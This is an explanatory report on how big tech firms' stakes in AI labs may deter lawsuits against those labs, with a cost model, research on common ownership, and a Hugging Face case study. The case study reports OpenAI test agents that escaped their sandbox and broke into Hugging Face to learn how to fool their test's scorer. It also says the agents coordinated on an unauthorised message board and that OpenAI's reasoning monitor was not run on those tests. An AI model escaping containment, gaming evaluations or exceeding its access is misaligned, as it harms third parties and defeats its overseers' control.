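# When the parties harmed by AI also own the AI labs

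## Who owns the AI labs, and how AI harms those owners

The companies best able to sue an AI lab are often its shareholders. A lab here means a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Training these models takes more money than ordinary start-up investors can supply and more computing power than a young company can build, so the labs got both from large technology companies and paid partly in shares. Those companies also run shops, search engines, video sites and software businesses, all of which AI can damage. Some media companies have bought or negotiated shares in AI developers too.

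This double position matters to outsiders because lawsuits are one of the main forms of external accountability, the pressure put on a lab by people who do not control it, such as courts, regulators, campaigners and the press. A harmed company that owns part of a lab may decide that suing would cost it more than it could win, or it may use its position to get the lab to fix the problem without going to court. Judging which is more likely in a given case takes some knowledge of who owns what, on what terms, and how the owner has been harmed.

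### The stakes

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so much of what outsiders know about its owners comes from what the owners themselves disclose. Microsoft put its stake at 27% in its annual report for the year to June 2026, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP in *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set out its plan to raise its stake to about 13% in *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (SoftBank Group, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk新聞 (2026) reported in *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* that SoftBank had finished paying.

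For two other OpenAI investors, Amazon and Nvidia, the sources give dollar amounts but not ownership percentages. Amazon's quarterly filing, which the financial data firm Calcbench quoted in *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), records $15 billion of OpenAI preferred stock. OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, committed $30 billion in the same funding round, according to ABI Research's *Amazon Invests in and Partners with OpenAI*.

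Anthropic's ownership is easier to see because it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and had to publish a prospectus, which Lichtenberg (2026) examined in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Unlike the other labs, xAI has a single corporate owner. Elon Musk's xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, so one firm now owns both a lab and a large platform.

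| Owner | Owns part or all of | Stake | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about 27% | June 2026 | CentrumXP |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | about 13%, for $64.6 billion | October 2026 | Newtalk新聞 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion paid, $35 billion more on conditions | February to March 2026 | Calcbench; OpenAI |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion committed | February 2026 | ABI Research |
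| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | November 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | November 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| SpaceX | xAI and X | 100% | February 2026 | the companies' announcements |

The 2026 funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that price, Amazon's first $15 billion comes to a little under 2% of the company, the full $50 billion to about 6%, and Nvidia's $30 billion to about 3.5%. Microsoft's 27% would be worth roughly $230 billion, well above the $135 billion that CentrumXP gave. These figures are rough, and Microsoft's percentage may have fallen since June as OpenAI raised more money.

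Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other. When Anthropic listed, a group of its suppliers, including Microsoft, agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, Technopolis News reported in *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

Amazon could substantially increase its stake in Anthropic, to 23.6%, by converting all the notes through which it lent the company money in 2023 and 2024. The notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, compared with a listing price of $83.

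Gains on this scale have already changed the owners' reported profits. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private holdings, mostly on Anthropic stock, Lichtenberg found. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its own Anthropic stake. Microsoft recorded a smaller gain of $5.9 billion over nine months, mainly because its share of OpenAI shrank while the price of the remaining stake rose faster, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

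### What comes with the shares

The fullest public account of the terms behind these stakes is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. It draws on information that the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to provide in January 2024, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. The companies' evidence stops at September 2024, and the staff withheld much of it to protect trade secrets, so the report often refers to "at least one partnership" without naming it. Its figures are now badly out of date, but the kinds of terms it describes are much less so.

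Cloud spending is the biggest of them. A lab that takes an investor's money usually promises to spend much of it on renting that investor's computers, which the FTC staff called "circular spending". The arrangement protects the investor, because the computers remain useful if the lab fails. One cloud company noted internally that if its lab ran out of money, the cloud company could rent the machines to somebody else or use them itself. When the FTC staff wrote, Anthropic had publicly promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. By November 2026, according to Lichtenberg, Anthropic had promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

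A large shareholder in a lab is usually also a large supplier to it, and the supply business may matter as much to the shareholder as the shares. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. The cloud companies also act as sales agents. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, mainly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale.

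Amazon and Google own 28% of Anthropic but have no say in choosing its directors, because their class of stock carries no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as "primarily strategic business partners". The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes that ordinary shareholders cast, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company has the authority to elect a majority of the board.

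Investors can also influence labs in less direct ways. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board but gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the relationship. For more than three years, one person was a director of both companies. FTC staff also found at least one partnership in which the investor's executives could advise the lab, and at least one in which the lab had to give its investor early notice of important decisions. They added that companies had used these rights to very different degrees, so the existence of a clause is weak evidence of actual influence.

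Some partnerships also include exclusive terms. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019. The two have since loosened those terms, and a change in April 2026 let OpenAI work with Amazon's cloud. Amazon is now the only outside cloud provider with the right to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a product for building and managing teams of AI agents. In one of the partnerships that the FTC staff studied, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before putting it on its investor's cloud.

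Information may be the least obvious benefit of ownership. One cloud company could see its lab's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another document described engineers on loan between partners as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge, and at least one investor planned to train its own models on the output of its lab's models. An outsider with a grievance would need a court's help to get this kind of information.

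### What competition authorities did

Regulators' reviews of partnerships between large technology companies and AI labs led to very little. The FTC staff drew no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law, although Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, warned in the FTC announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in". The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic in 2024 and finished reviewing Microsoft's stake in OpenAI in March 2025. It decided each time that it had no grounds for a merger investigation. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI.

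The US Department of Justice went furthest, asking a court in November 2024 to make Google sell its holdings in AI companies, including Anthropic. A federal judge had ruled that August that Google held an illegal monopoly in online search. Anthropic objected to the proposed sale. In March 2025 the department withdrew the request, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a fast-moving industry, and asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments. Google kept its shares and has since bought many more.

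All of these reviews were about control and market power, not whether a shareholder will still take a lab to court. Khan was still worried in November 2026, when she told the news site Axios that the Anthropic stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared. Anthropic's prospectus describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" all at once.

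### How AI can harm an owner

A company with a stake in a lab can suffer at least five kinds of harm from AI:

- A lab copies the company's films, articles, songs or code to train a model, or the model produces close imitations of them.
- A lab's AI agents break into the company's computers, or use its website in ways it has forbidden.
- Customers ask a chatbot instead of visiting the company's shop, news site or search engine.
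- People use a lab's model to make fake videos, sexual images or scams, and aim them at the company's users.
- Someone sues the lab and names the company as well, because it sold, hosted or helped to build the model.

The law treats these harms differently. Copying may infringe copyright, and a break-in may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US statute that lets victims sue if their losses exceed a fairly low threshold. Losing customers to a better product is ordinary competition and gives an owner no claim. Those losses can still matter in a copyright case, because a judge deciding whether copying was "fair use" (copying that US law allows without permission) must weigh its effect on the market for the original. Abuse of a platform's users mostly harms the users, and the platform may have little more than a complaint that someone broke its terms of service. An owner that shares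 liability with a lab is a defendant, and may benefit from helping the lab win. An owner that does not sue may therefore have no claim to bring.

### How a lawsuit puts pressure on a lab

In US copyright cases, a copyright owner that registered its works in time can seek statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. A publisher with 10,000 such works in a training set could therefore seek between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion. That range is one reason a lab may prefer to settle even when it thinks its defence is good.

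A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a lab to do something or to stop. It might require the lab to delete copied books, block certain outputs or keep its agents off a website. If the lab has already built its products on the disputed material, an injunction can be worse than paying.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Lawyers can demand internal messages, training records and safety tests, and can question employees under oath. Judges often let companies keep the material confidential, so the public may see only what reaches a hearing or trial. Discovery can still reveal information that a lab would never volunteer to a journalist.

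Precedent is how one ruling affects later cases. A federal trial judge's decision may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them, while a federal appeals court's decision binds the trial courts in its region. One well-funded plaintiff that pursues its case through an appeal can therefore resolve a legal question for thousands of others. If it accepts a settlement payment before then, the question stays open.

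A party needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, before it can sue. In federal court, a plaintiff must show that it suffered a real injury, that the defendant caused the injury and that the court can remedy it. Copyright law also requires the plaintiff to hold one of the exclusive rights in the work that was copied. If a film studio doesn't sue a lab for copying its films, a campaign group concerned about AI cannot sue in its place.

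A licence or a release can prevent a company from suing a lab. A licence is a contract that lets the lab use the company's material in return for a fee or some other benefit. It doesn't give the company any ownership of the lab, although the same deal may also include shares. A release is a promise to give up legal claims, usually as part of a settlement or a licence. A licence normally covers future use and a release covers past use, so a company that signs both may have nothing left to sue about.

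A company that does not sue can still take a side in a lawsuit by filing an amicus brief, a written argument to the court from someone who is not a party to the case. The filer does not need standing, but it cannot collect damages, obtain discovery or stop the parties from settling.

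## How owning part of a lab changes the decision to sue

A company considering suing an AI lab normally compares what it might win with what the case would cost. If it owns part of the lab, it indirectly pays part of any award itself, and a ruling that hurts the lab also lowers the value of the company's stake. If it also does business with the lab, it may lose that business. Litigation restraint means not suing over a harm one could sue for, because suing would damage one's own stake or business ties. Rough numbers help show when restraint is plausible, and the shares matter less than one might expect.

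### The calculation

Take a company that owns no shares in the lab. It has a chance *p* of winning damages *D*, and the case will cost it *c* in legal fees whether it wins or loses. Suing pays on average if

*pD* > *c*

Suing is less attractive if the company also owns a share *s* of the lab. If the company wins, the lab pays *D*, and the company bears *sD* of that as a part owner. The ruling also makes other injured companies more likely to sue and may force the lab to buy licences or rebuild products. If these effects reduce the lab's value by a further *L*, a win costs the company *s*(*D* + *L*) through its shares. Since the company wins with probability *p*, the expected cost is *ps*(*D* + *L*).

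The last term is *B*, the profit the company would lose if the lab cut back its business with it. *B* doesn't depend on who wins, since the lab's managers may retaliate over a lawsuit that the lab goes on to defeat. The company sues only if

*pD* − *c* − *ps*(*D* + *L*) − *B* > 0

The table uses a hypothetical case. The chance of winning is 50%, the damages are $1 billion, the precedent would reduce the lab's value by another $20 billion, and the legal fees are $50 million. The 3.5% and 27% stakes are roughly what Nvidia and Microsoft hold in OpenAI. The 0.2% stake is about what $1.7 billion would have bought at OpenAI's 2026 valuation.

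| Stake in the lab | Expected damages minus legal fees | Expected loss on the shares | Net value of suing if *B* = 0 | Net value of suing if *B* = $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $450m | $0 | +$450m | −$50m |
| 0.2% | $450m | $21m | +$429m | −$71m |
| 3.5% | $450m | $367.5m | +$82.5m | −$417.5m |
| 27% | $450m | $2,835m | −$2,385m | −$2,885m |

If a harmed party has no business to lose, suing stops paying once its stake in the lab reaches about 4.3%. In general, the break-even stake is (*pD* − *c* − *B*) / [*p*(*D* + *L*)].

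The result depends heavily on *L*, the number outsiders are least able to estimate. If a win set no precedent, suing would pay unless the company owned at least 90% of the lab. With *L* at $5 billion the break-even stake is 15%, and with *L* at $100 billion it is 0.9%. The precedent would have to take about $449 billion off the lab's value for the shares alone to deter a 0.2% holder from suing. That is more than half of investors' valuation of OpenAI in the 2026 round. A small stake is therefore rarely a good explanation for a company's decision not to sue, though a stake of Microsoft's size could be.

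*L* should include only the damage that this company's own lawsuit adds. If a dozen others are already suing over the same conduct, a ruling may come anyway, and one more plaintiff does little harm to the lab. Suing therefore costs a part owner less, but waiting also becomes more attractive because others are paying to settle the legal question.

The decision is harder for a company that owns parts of several labs, because a ruling against one can affect the others. A copyright ruling against OpenAI would probably weaken Anthropic's legal position too, so Amazon, which owns part of both, would have to count losses on both stakes. A ruling about something only OpenAI did, such as a break-in, might instead send customers to Anthropic, and Amazon might lose less or even gain.

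The 27% owner would much rather settle than win at trial. Suppose the lab pays it $400 million and no court issues a ruling. The owner bears $108 million of that through its shares and comes out $292 million ahead, before legal fees. But the lab's lawyers know that a trial would cost this owner far more than it could gain, so its threat to go to trial isn't very credible, and they may offer it little.

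### The business tie

The last column of the table matters more for most companies. With $500 million of profit at risk, neither the 0.2% holder nor a company with no shares would sue, so owning shares makes almost no difference. A *B* of this size is plausible, given that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in a single quarter (though revenue is not profit).

If a company owns part of a lab and has not sued it, an outsider may conclude that the stake is the main reason, when the cloud contract or licence the company signed on the same day had a larger effect.

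Patent law is a good source of evidence on the decision to sue, because researchers can count patent suits and match them to companies. Lanjouw and Schankerman's *Enforcement of Patent Rights in the United States* linked patents to federal court records for 1978 to 1999 and found that a patent was much more likely to be litigated if its owner was an individual or a firm with few patents. Firms with many patents have something to trade, and they deal with the same rivals repeatedly, so they have other ways to resolve a dispute.

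Some companies that cannot comfortably sue a partner let an outsider do it. *Patent Privateering* (2025) examines sales of patents to "trolls", firms that make their money by enforcing patents rather than by making products. These sales were more pronounced in technology areas with frequent litigation or a lot of collaboration between companies, where suing directly would be most awkward. Well-resourced firms made a disproportionate share of the sales. After a sale, the seller's peers filed fewer patents, so the tactic seems to hurt competitors even though the seller does not sue them itself. Counting only the lawsuits these companies filed would therefore understate how aggressive they were.

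Business ties don't always prevent a lawsuit. *Dear Enemy* (Vasudeva, Jones and Leiponen, 2018) points out that Samsung kept supplying Apple after their 2012 patent trial, and argues that rivals may have little choice about working together even while they are in court. In the formula, *B* is the profit that a company expects to lose, which may be far less than the full value of the relationship. A lab can't easily punish its supplier for suing if no other supplier has enough computers, or if the lab has already committed to paying, as Anthropic has with Amazon and Google.

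### What others lose when a company does not sue

A company's decision to sue affects people who have no part in making it. In *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1982) gave two reasons why the number of lawsuits will usually be wrong from society's point of view. A plaintiff counts its own legal fees but ignores the defendant's, which leads to too many lawsuits. Companies take more care when they expect victims to sue, and much of the benefit goes to people who aren't involved in any lawsuit. Plaintiffs ignore this deterrent benefit, which leads to too few lawsuits. Either effect can be larger, so the theory gives no general reason to want more litigation or less. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell 1997) extended the argument to the choice between settlement and trial and to how much the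 parties spend on a case.

A stake changes both of these incentives. A part owner bears some of the lab's legal fees, which slightly corrects the tendency to sue too much. But the stake also discourages suits that would deter harm. Much of *L* is money that the lab would have to pay to other victims or spend on not harming them. An ordinary plaintiff ignores this benefit to others, while a part owner counts its share of the lab's spending as a loss.

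Suppose, in the example above, that a win would prevent $4 billion of harm to other companies, after subtracting what prevention costs the labs. With a 50% chance of winning, the lawsuit has an expected benefit of $2 billion to everyone combined, while the two sides would spend perhaps $100 million on legal fees. Damages don't affect the total because one party pays them to another. The 27% owner still expects to lose about $2.4 billion by suing, so it won't.

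When a harmed shareholder doesn't sue, one loss is the evidence that discovery could have produced. A large shareholder may miss that evidence less than an outsider would, because its contracts can already give it information about the lab's business. The people who most need discovery are often the least able to afford a lawsuit.

If the companies with the most money and the clearest ownership records don't sue, plaintiffs with weaker cases will argue the legal question instead. They may settle early, or lose and set a precedent that makes later cases harder to win.

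The loss of deterrence is hard to measure, but research on drug companies suggests how it could work. A firm can learn a rival's secrets through a partner they share. Belderbos (2022), in *R&D Collaboration With Common Partners*, reports evidence from patents that a reputation for aggressive litigation may help a firm limit such leaks. The effect was weaker when the shared partner was a university or public research institute. If a willingness to sue has this kind of value, the formula understates the case for suing, because a company that sues one lab may also get better treatment from the others. Reluctance to sue also puts everyone else at risk, because a lab has less reason to be careful when its most likely plaintiffs are its own shareholders and suppliers.

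### Why an owner might prevent the harm instead

However, owning part of a lab may give a harmed party a faster remedy than suing. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they mostly come after the damage. An owner losing money because of a lab's conduct has a reason to stop it, and may be able to raise the problem directly with the lab's managers instead of waiting years for a ruling.

Suppose the conduct costs the owner $300 million a year and the lab could prevent it for $200 million. Prevention is worth the money, but a lab that expects no lawsuit saves $200 million by doing nothing. An owner with 3.5% of the lab would bear $7 million of the cost of prevention and gain $300 million, so it should push hard for prevention. Economists have a more general version of this argument, in which joint ownership reduces conflicts that the parties could not foresee well enough to write into a contract.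 On this view, fewer lawsuits between a lab and its owners could simply mean that they have fewer unresolved disputes.

The owner needs some way to influence the lab. Shares without votes may not be enough, although an owner that is also a large customer or supplier has other leverage.

A bigger weakness is that the argument covers only harm to the owner. Suppose a lab's AI agents have been breaking into the computers of many companies. The lab could spend $200 million to improve its controls generally, or $10 million to keep its agents away from the owner's systems. Either measure ends the owner's losses. The lab saves $190 million by choosing the narrower one, and the owner has no financial reason to object. Other companies remain exposed, and without a lawsuit they may not find out about the problem.

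Sometimes a lab can't fix a problem for one owner alone. If the problem lies in how the model behaves, the lab may have to correct it for everyone, and the owner's private pressure then protects other people too. How much the public benefits from such pressure therefore depends a lot on technical details that outsiders seldom see.

### Do companies with shared investors sue each other less?

Much research covers a related situation called common ownership, in which the same investor holds shares in both the injured company and the company that injured it, as large fund managers often do. The economists Ederer and Tecu, in a review for competition lawyers, explain that common ownership might soften competition without explicit collusion, because it may align the companies' incentives. Suing each other less would be another form of softer competition.

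The most direct test comes from *Does shareholder overlap alleviate patent holdup?* (Geng, Hau and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 5,463 US patent cases between listed companies from 1992 to 2015 and kept those in which the defendant had cited the plaintiff's patents in its own filings during the previous ten years. A citation suggests that the defendant's product builds on the plaintiff's invention, which gives the plaintiff a possible reason to sue. The final sample had 846 pairs of companies that went to court. For each pair, the researchers looked for up to two companies similar to the defendant that had also cited the plaintiff's patents but that the plaintiff had not sued, which gave 1,536 comparison pairs.

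The measure of overlap takes the smaller of each investor's holdings in the two companies and adds these up across investors. If investor A owns 3% of one company and 2% of the other, and investor B owns 5% and 6%, the overlap is 2% + 5% = 7%. The measure excludes exchange-traded funds, since an investor that only tracks an index may have little interest in resolving disputes.

The average overlap was slightly lower for pairs that went to court (23.0%) than for those that did not (24.9%). With controls for the defendant's size, research spending and other characteristics, an increase of one standard deviation in overlap (18.8 percentage points) was associated with a probability of a lawsuit that was 12 percentage points lower.

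The 12-point reduction is measured within a sample where more than a third of the pairs were in court, because the researchers built it that way. Among all pairs of companies in the same industry with a citation link, the litigation rate was only 0.168%, so it could not fall by 12 points. The result is closer to a one-third reduction in the sample's own rate. The paper's introduction makes a smaller claim, a 12% reduction in litigation risk.

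The litigation finding is also a correlation, and investors might prefer to hold pairs of companies that have good relations. Geng and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations for their finding on the success of patents. When they replaced the real patent owners with similar companies that the defendant had not cited, the link with ownership overlap disappeared. They did not run that check on lawsuits, so the litigation finding has less support than the rest of the paper.

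The paper does give an example of how a common owner might act. An executive of the pension investor TIAA-CREF said in a speech that his fund owned shares on both sides of Pennzoil v. Texaco and Apple v. Microsoft, and had pressed the companies to resolve their disputes faster. The paper also cites He, Xia and Zhao, who found that media companies covered a defendant more favourably during a lawsuit if they shared large investors with it. If that holds more widely, shared ownership could weaken pressure from both lawsuits and the press.

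Studies of the drug industry cover a later stage, after one company has sued. In the US, a generic drug maker can challenge the patents on a brand-name drug before they expire. The brand-name company often responds with a lawsuit, and the two sometimes settle, with the brand-name company paying the generic company to delay entering the market. Gerakos and Xie (2019), in *Institutional Horizontal Shareholdings and Generic Entry in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied 666 of these suits. They measured how much the generic company's shareholders owned of the brand-name company, relative to their holdings in the generic company. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the probability of settlement by 5.8 percentage points, or 16% of the average rate.

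To get closer to a causal estimate, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which combined two large portfolios for reasons that probably had little to do with drug patents. The merger changed the overlap in ownership between some companies more than others. This method gave an estimated effect of 14 points.

These settlements also show that ending a dispute peacefully can hurt outsiders. The FTC estimated in 2010 that settlements with a payment kept generic drugs off the market nearly 17 months longer than those without one, and that such deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. Shareholders of both companies can profit from such a deal while patients pay more.

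Schmalz and Xie (2022), in *Do Corporations Maximize their Own Value?*, found a smaller effect on settlement, 4.2 points. When the companies settled, the generic company's share price tended to fall and the brand-name company's tended to rise. The generic company's largest shareholders made more on their brand-name shares than they lost on their generic ones. This is about as close as the research comes to showing that a company gave up its own legal advantage for the sake of its owners' other investments.

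The two drug papers share an author but don't fully agree. Gerakos and Xie found no sign that common ownership affects which generic company enters a market, whereas Schmalz and Xie found that it predicts who enters first. Schmalz and Xie also criticise the earlier work for leaving out company insiders and other large shareholders, and for having no causal evidence. The 2019 version of the earlier work did use the BlackRock merger, so the criticism about causal evidence seems to fit better with the four-page version, *The Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Xie and Gerakos, 2020).

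Lambert and Sykuta, however, argue in *The Case for Doing Nothing About Institutional Investors’ Common Ownership* that the problem is overblown and that the proposed remedies would leave society worse off. They focus on small stakes held by investment funds, and that focus is also the main weakness of this research as a guide to AI labs. A fund manager with 5% of two companies has to persuade other people to drop a lawsuit. When Amazon or Microsoft owns shares in a lab, the executives who would approve the lawsuit are also responsible for the value of those shares. This incentive is more direct, so the effect could well be stronger, but the patent and drug studies did not measure it.

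### Telling restraint from other reasons for silence

Most companies that could sue don't, so when a part owner doesn't sue, that is weak evidence that it held back because of its stake. Four questions help separate this kind of restraint from more ordinary explanations.

1. Did the company have a claim it could use? If the law doesn't recognise the harm, or the company lacks standing or has signed the claim away, *p* in the formula is zero and the stake makes no difference.

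2. Did it sue others over the same conduct? This is probably the most useful comparison. If a company sues one lab for copying its work and leaves alone another that did the same, it evidently thinks the law is good enough and the cost bearable. The conduct does have to be the same, and the company may have picked the defendant with the worst evidence against it.

3. Did its behaviour change when the tie began or ended? A company that complained loudly until it bought shares and then went quiet looks restrained. The date alone can mislead, though, because the same deal may include a licence or a payment that settles the complaint. That company has sold its claim, perhaps at a fair price. A lawsuit that follows soon after a tie ends is harder to explain away.

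4. Do cost, weak law or the company's own use of AI explain the silence as well? A company that trains its own models may want courts to allow copying, and would lose from a victory even if it owned no shares in the lab. Similar companies without a stake are the natural comparison. If they have stayed out of court too, the stake probably explains little.

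## Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked and an OpenAI shareholder is buying

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Seven weeks later Nvidia, which owns part of OpenAI, agreed to buy Hugging Face. The harm came from a lab losing control of its agents, so the case bears more directly on safety than a copyright dispute does. Hugging Face has not sued, and the dates don't fit well with the idea that Nvidia's interests are the reason.

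### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online anyway, entered Hugging Face's servers, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

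OpenAI later let two outside groups study what the agents had done: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

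The intrusion ended on July 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly a day later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

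### What Hugging Face asked for

In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly demanded that OpenAI release the agents' traces, the full records of what they did, so that any researcher could study them. He also demanded $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that nothing obliged OpenAI to agree to either demand.

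If OpenAI had agreed to Delangue's requests, the public might have gained more than from a typical lawsuit, because other companies and researchers could have shared the benefits. In a lawsuit, damages would have gone to Hugging Face alone, and a judge might well have kept the agents' records confidential. The weakness of Delangue's approach was that OpenAI could decline.

When CNN asked Delangue on July 31 whether Hugging Face would take legal action if OpenAI didn't commit the $100 million, he replied, "We don't want to" (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He called his company "a tiny startup with like 200 people" and said it didn't necessarily have the legal resources for a case or want to spend time on one. He also said that AI needed more collaboration and that OpenAI had been a good partner even before the hack.

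In the same interview he called the attack a crime and said the law should hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but he preferred that someone other than Hugging Face enforce it. A nonprofit and the state of California have since sued OpenAI over the hack.

OpenAI gave Hugging Face some help. It joined the forensic investigation, contributed to Hugging Face's own report, and admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' security abilities, according to the incident page that OpenAI (2026) updated through July and August. OpenAI's researchers also shared about 1,300 agent transcripts with METR and Redwood. This partly met Delangue's first demand, but the public got only excerpts.

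eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to provide the computing power or release the traces. OpenAI's long account of August 26 mentions neither request.

### Two companies' accounts of one hack

Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report in late July, covering about 17,600 actions by the agents and including lines of code and evidence from its own systems. At about the same time, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement. Forlini (2026) put the contrast in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The bullet points included facts that Hugging Face could not have discovered alone. In them, OpenAI named the software through which the agents had reached the internet and disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

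OpenAI's full 37-page report followed on August 26. Forlini found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's because it was almost all text, with a timeline at the end and no code. It also left out the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. OpenAI's blog post from the same day was more vivid and quoted the agents' reasoning and some of their messages to one another.

That post contains admissions that a plaintiff's lawyer would value more than code. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the unauthorised message board. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

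The 91-page METR and Redwood report, the longest of the three, changed the public explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mostly wanted to know how the scorer would check them.

OpenAI chose to give Wijk and colleagues this access, and it set conditions. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They stood by their findings, but disclosed in a footnote that worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

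The agreement also limited what they could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary, lists several subjects that were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem properly. These would be central to any lawsuit about whether OpenAI had been careless. Hugging Face could use discovery to demand the internal messages from May and question the people who restarted the tests in July, and a judge would settle disputes about scope.

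### The owners

Nvidia was already a shareholder in Hugging Face when the agents broke in. It had joined a 2023 funding round that valued the company at $4.5 billion, according to *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026). Google, Amazon and Salesforce also invested in that round. At least two of Hugging Face's backers, Nvidia and Amazon, also owned part of OpenAI, and Google owned part of Anthropic. None of them has disclosed how much of Hugging Face it holds. A minority investor in a start-up usually cannot stop it from suing, though some negotiate a board seat or a veto over certain decisions.

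The Financial Times reported that in 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation, because it would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted the platform to stay independent. Delangue did not confirm this when reporters asked him, and said that coverage of the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality".

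On September 3, 2026, Delangue agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the price as $12,930,300,000 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). He wrote that Delangue had approached him, and he promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and every make of chip. Shareholders get about $11.9 billion of the price, about 70% more than the valuation in the reported 2025 offer. Up to $1 billion pays for shares to keep employees at the company.

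The purchase has not closed, and on December 4 it still needed regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The reported questions are about competition, as in the earlier reviews of the cloud companies' stakes in labs, and none concerns what would happen to a legal claim against OpenAI.

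Nvidia has committed $30 billion to OpenAI, which has been one of its major customers. But OpenAI and other labs that keep their models closed are designing their own chips so they can buy fewer from Nvidia. Forlini says this is partly why Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, where developers share open models. In his account, Nvidia expects much of its future revenue to come from people running those models.

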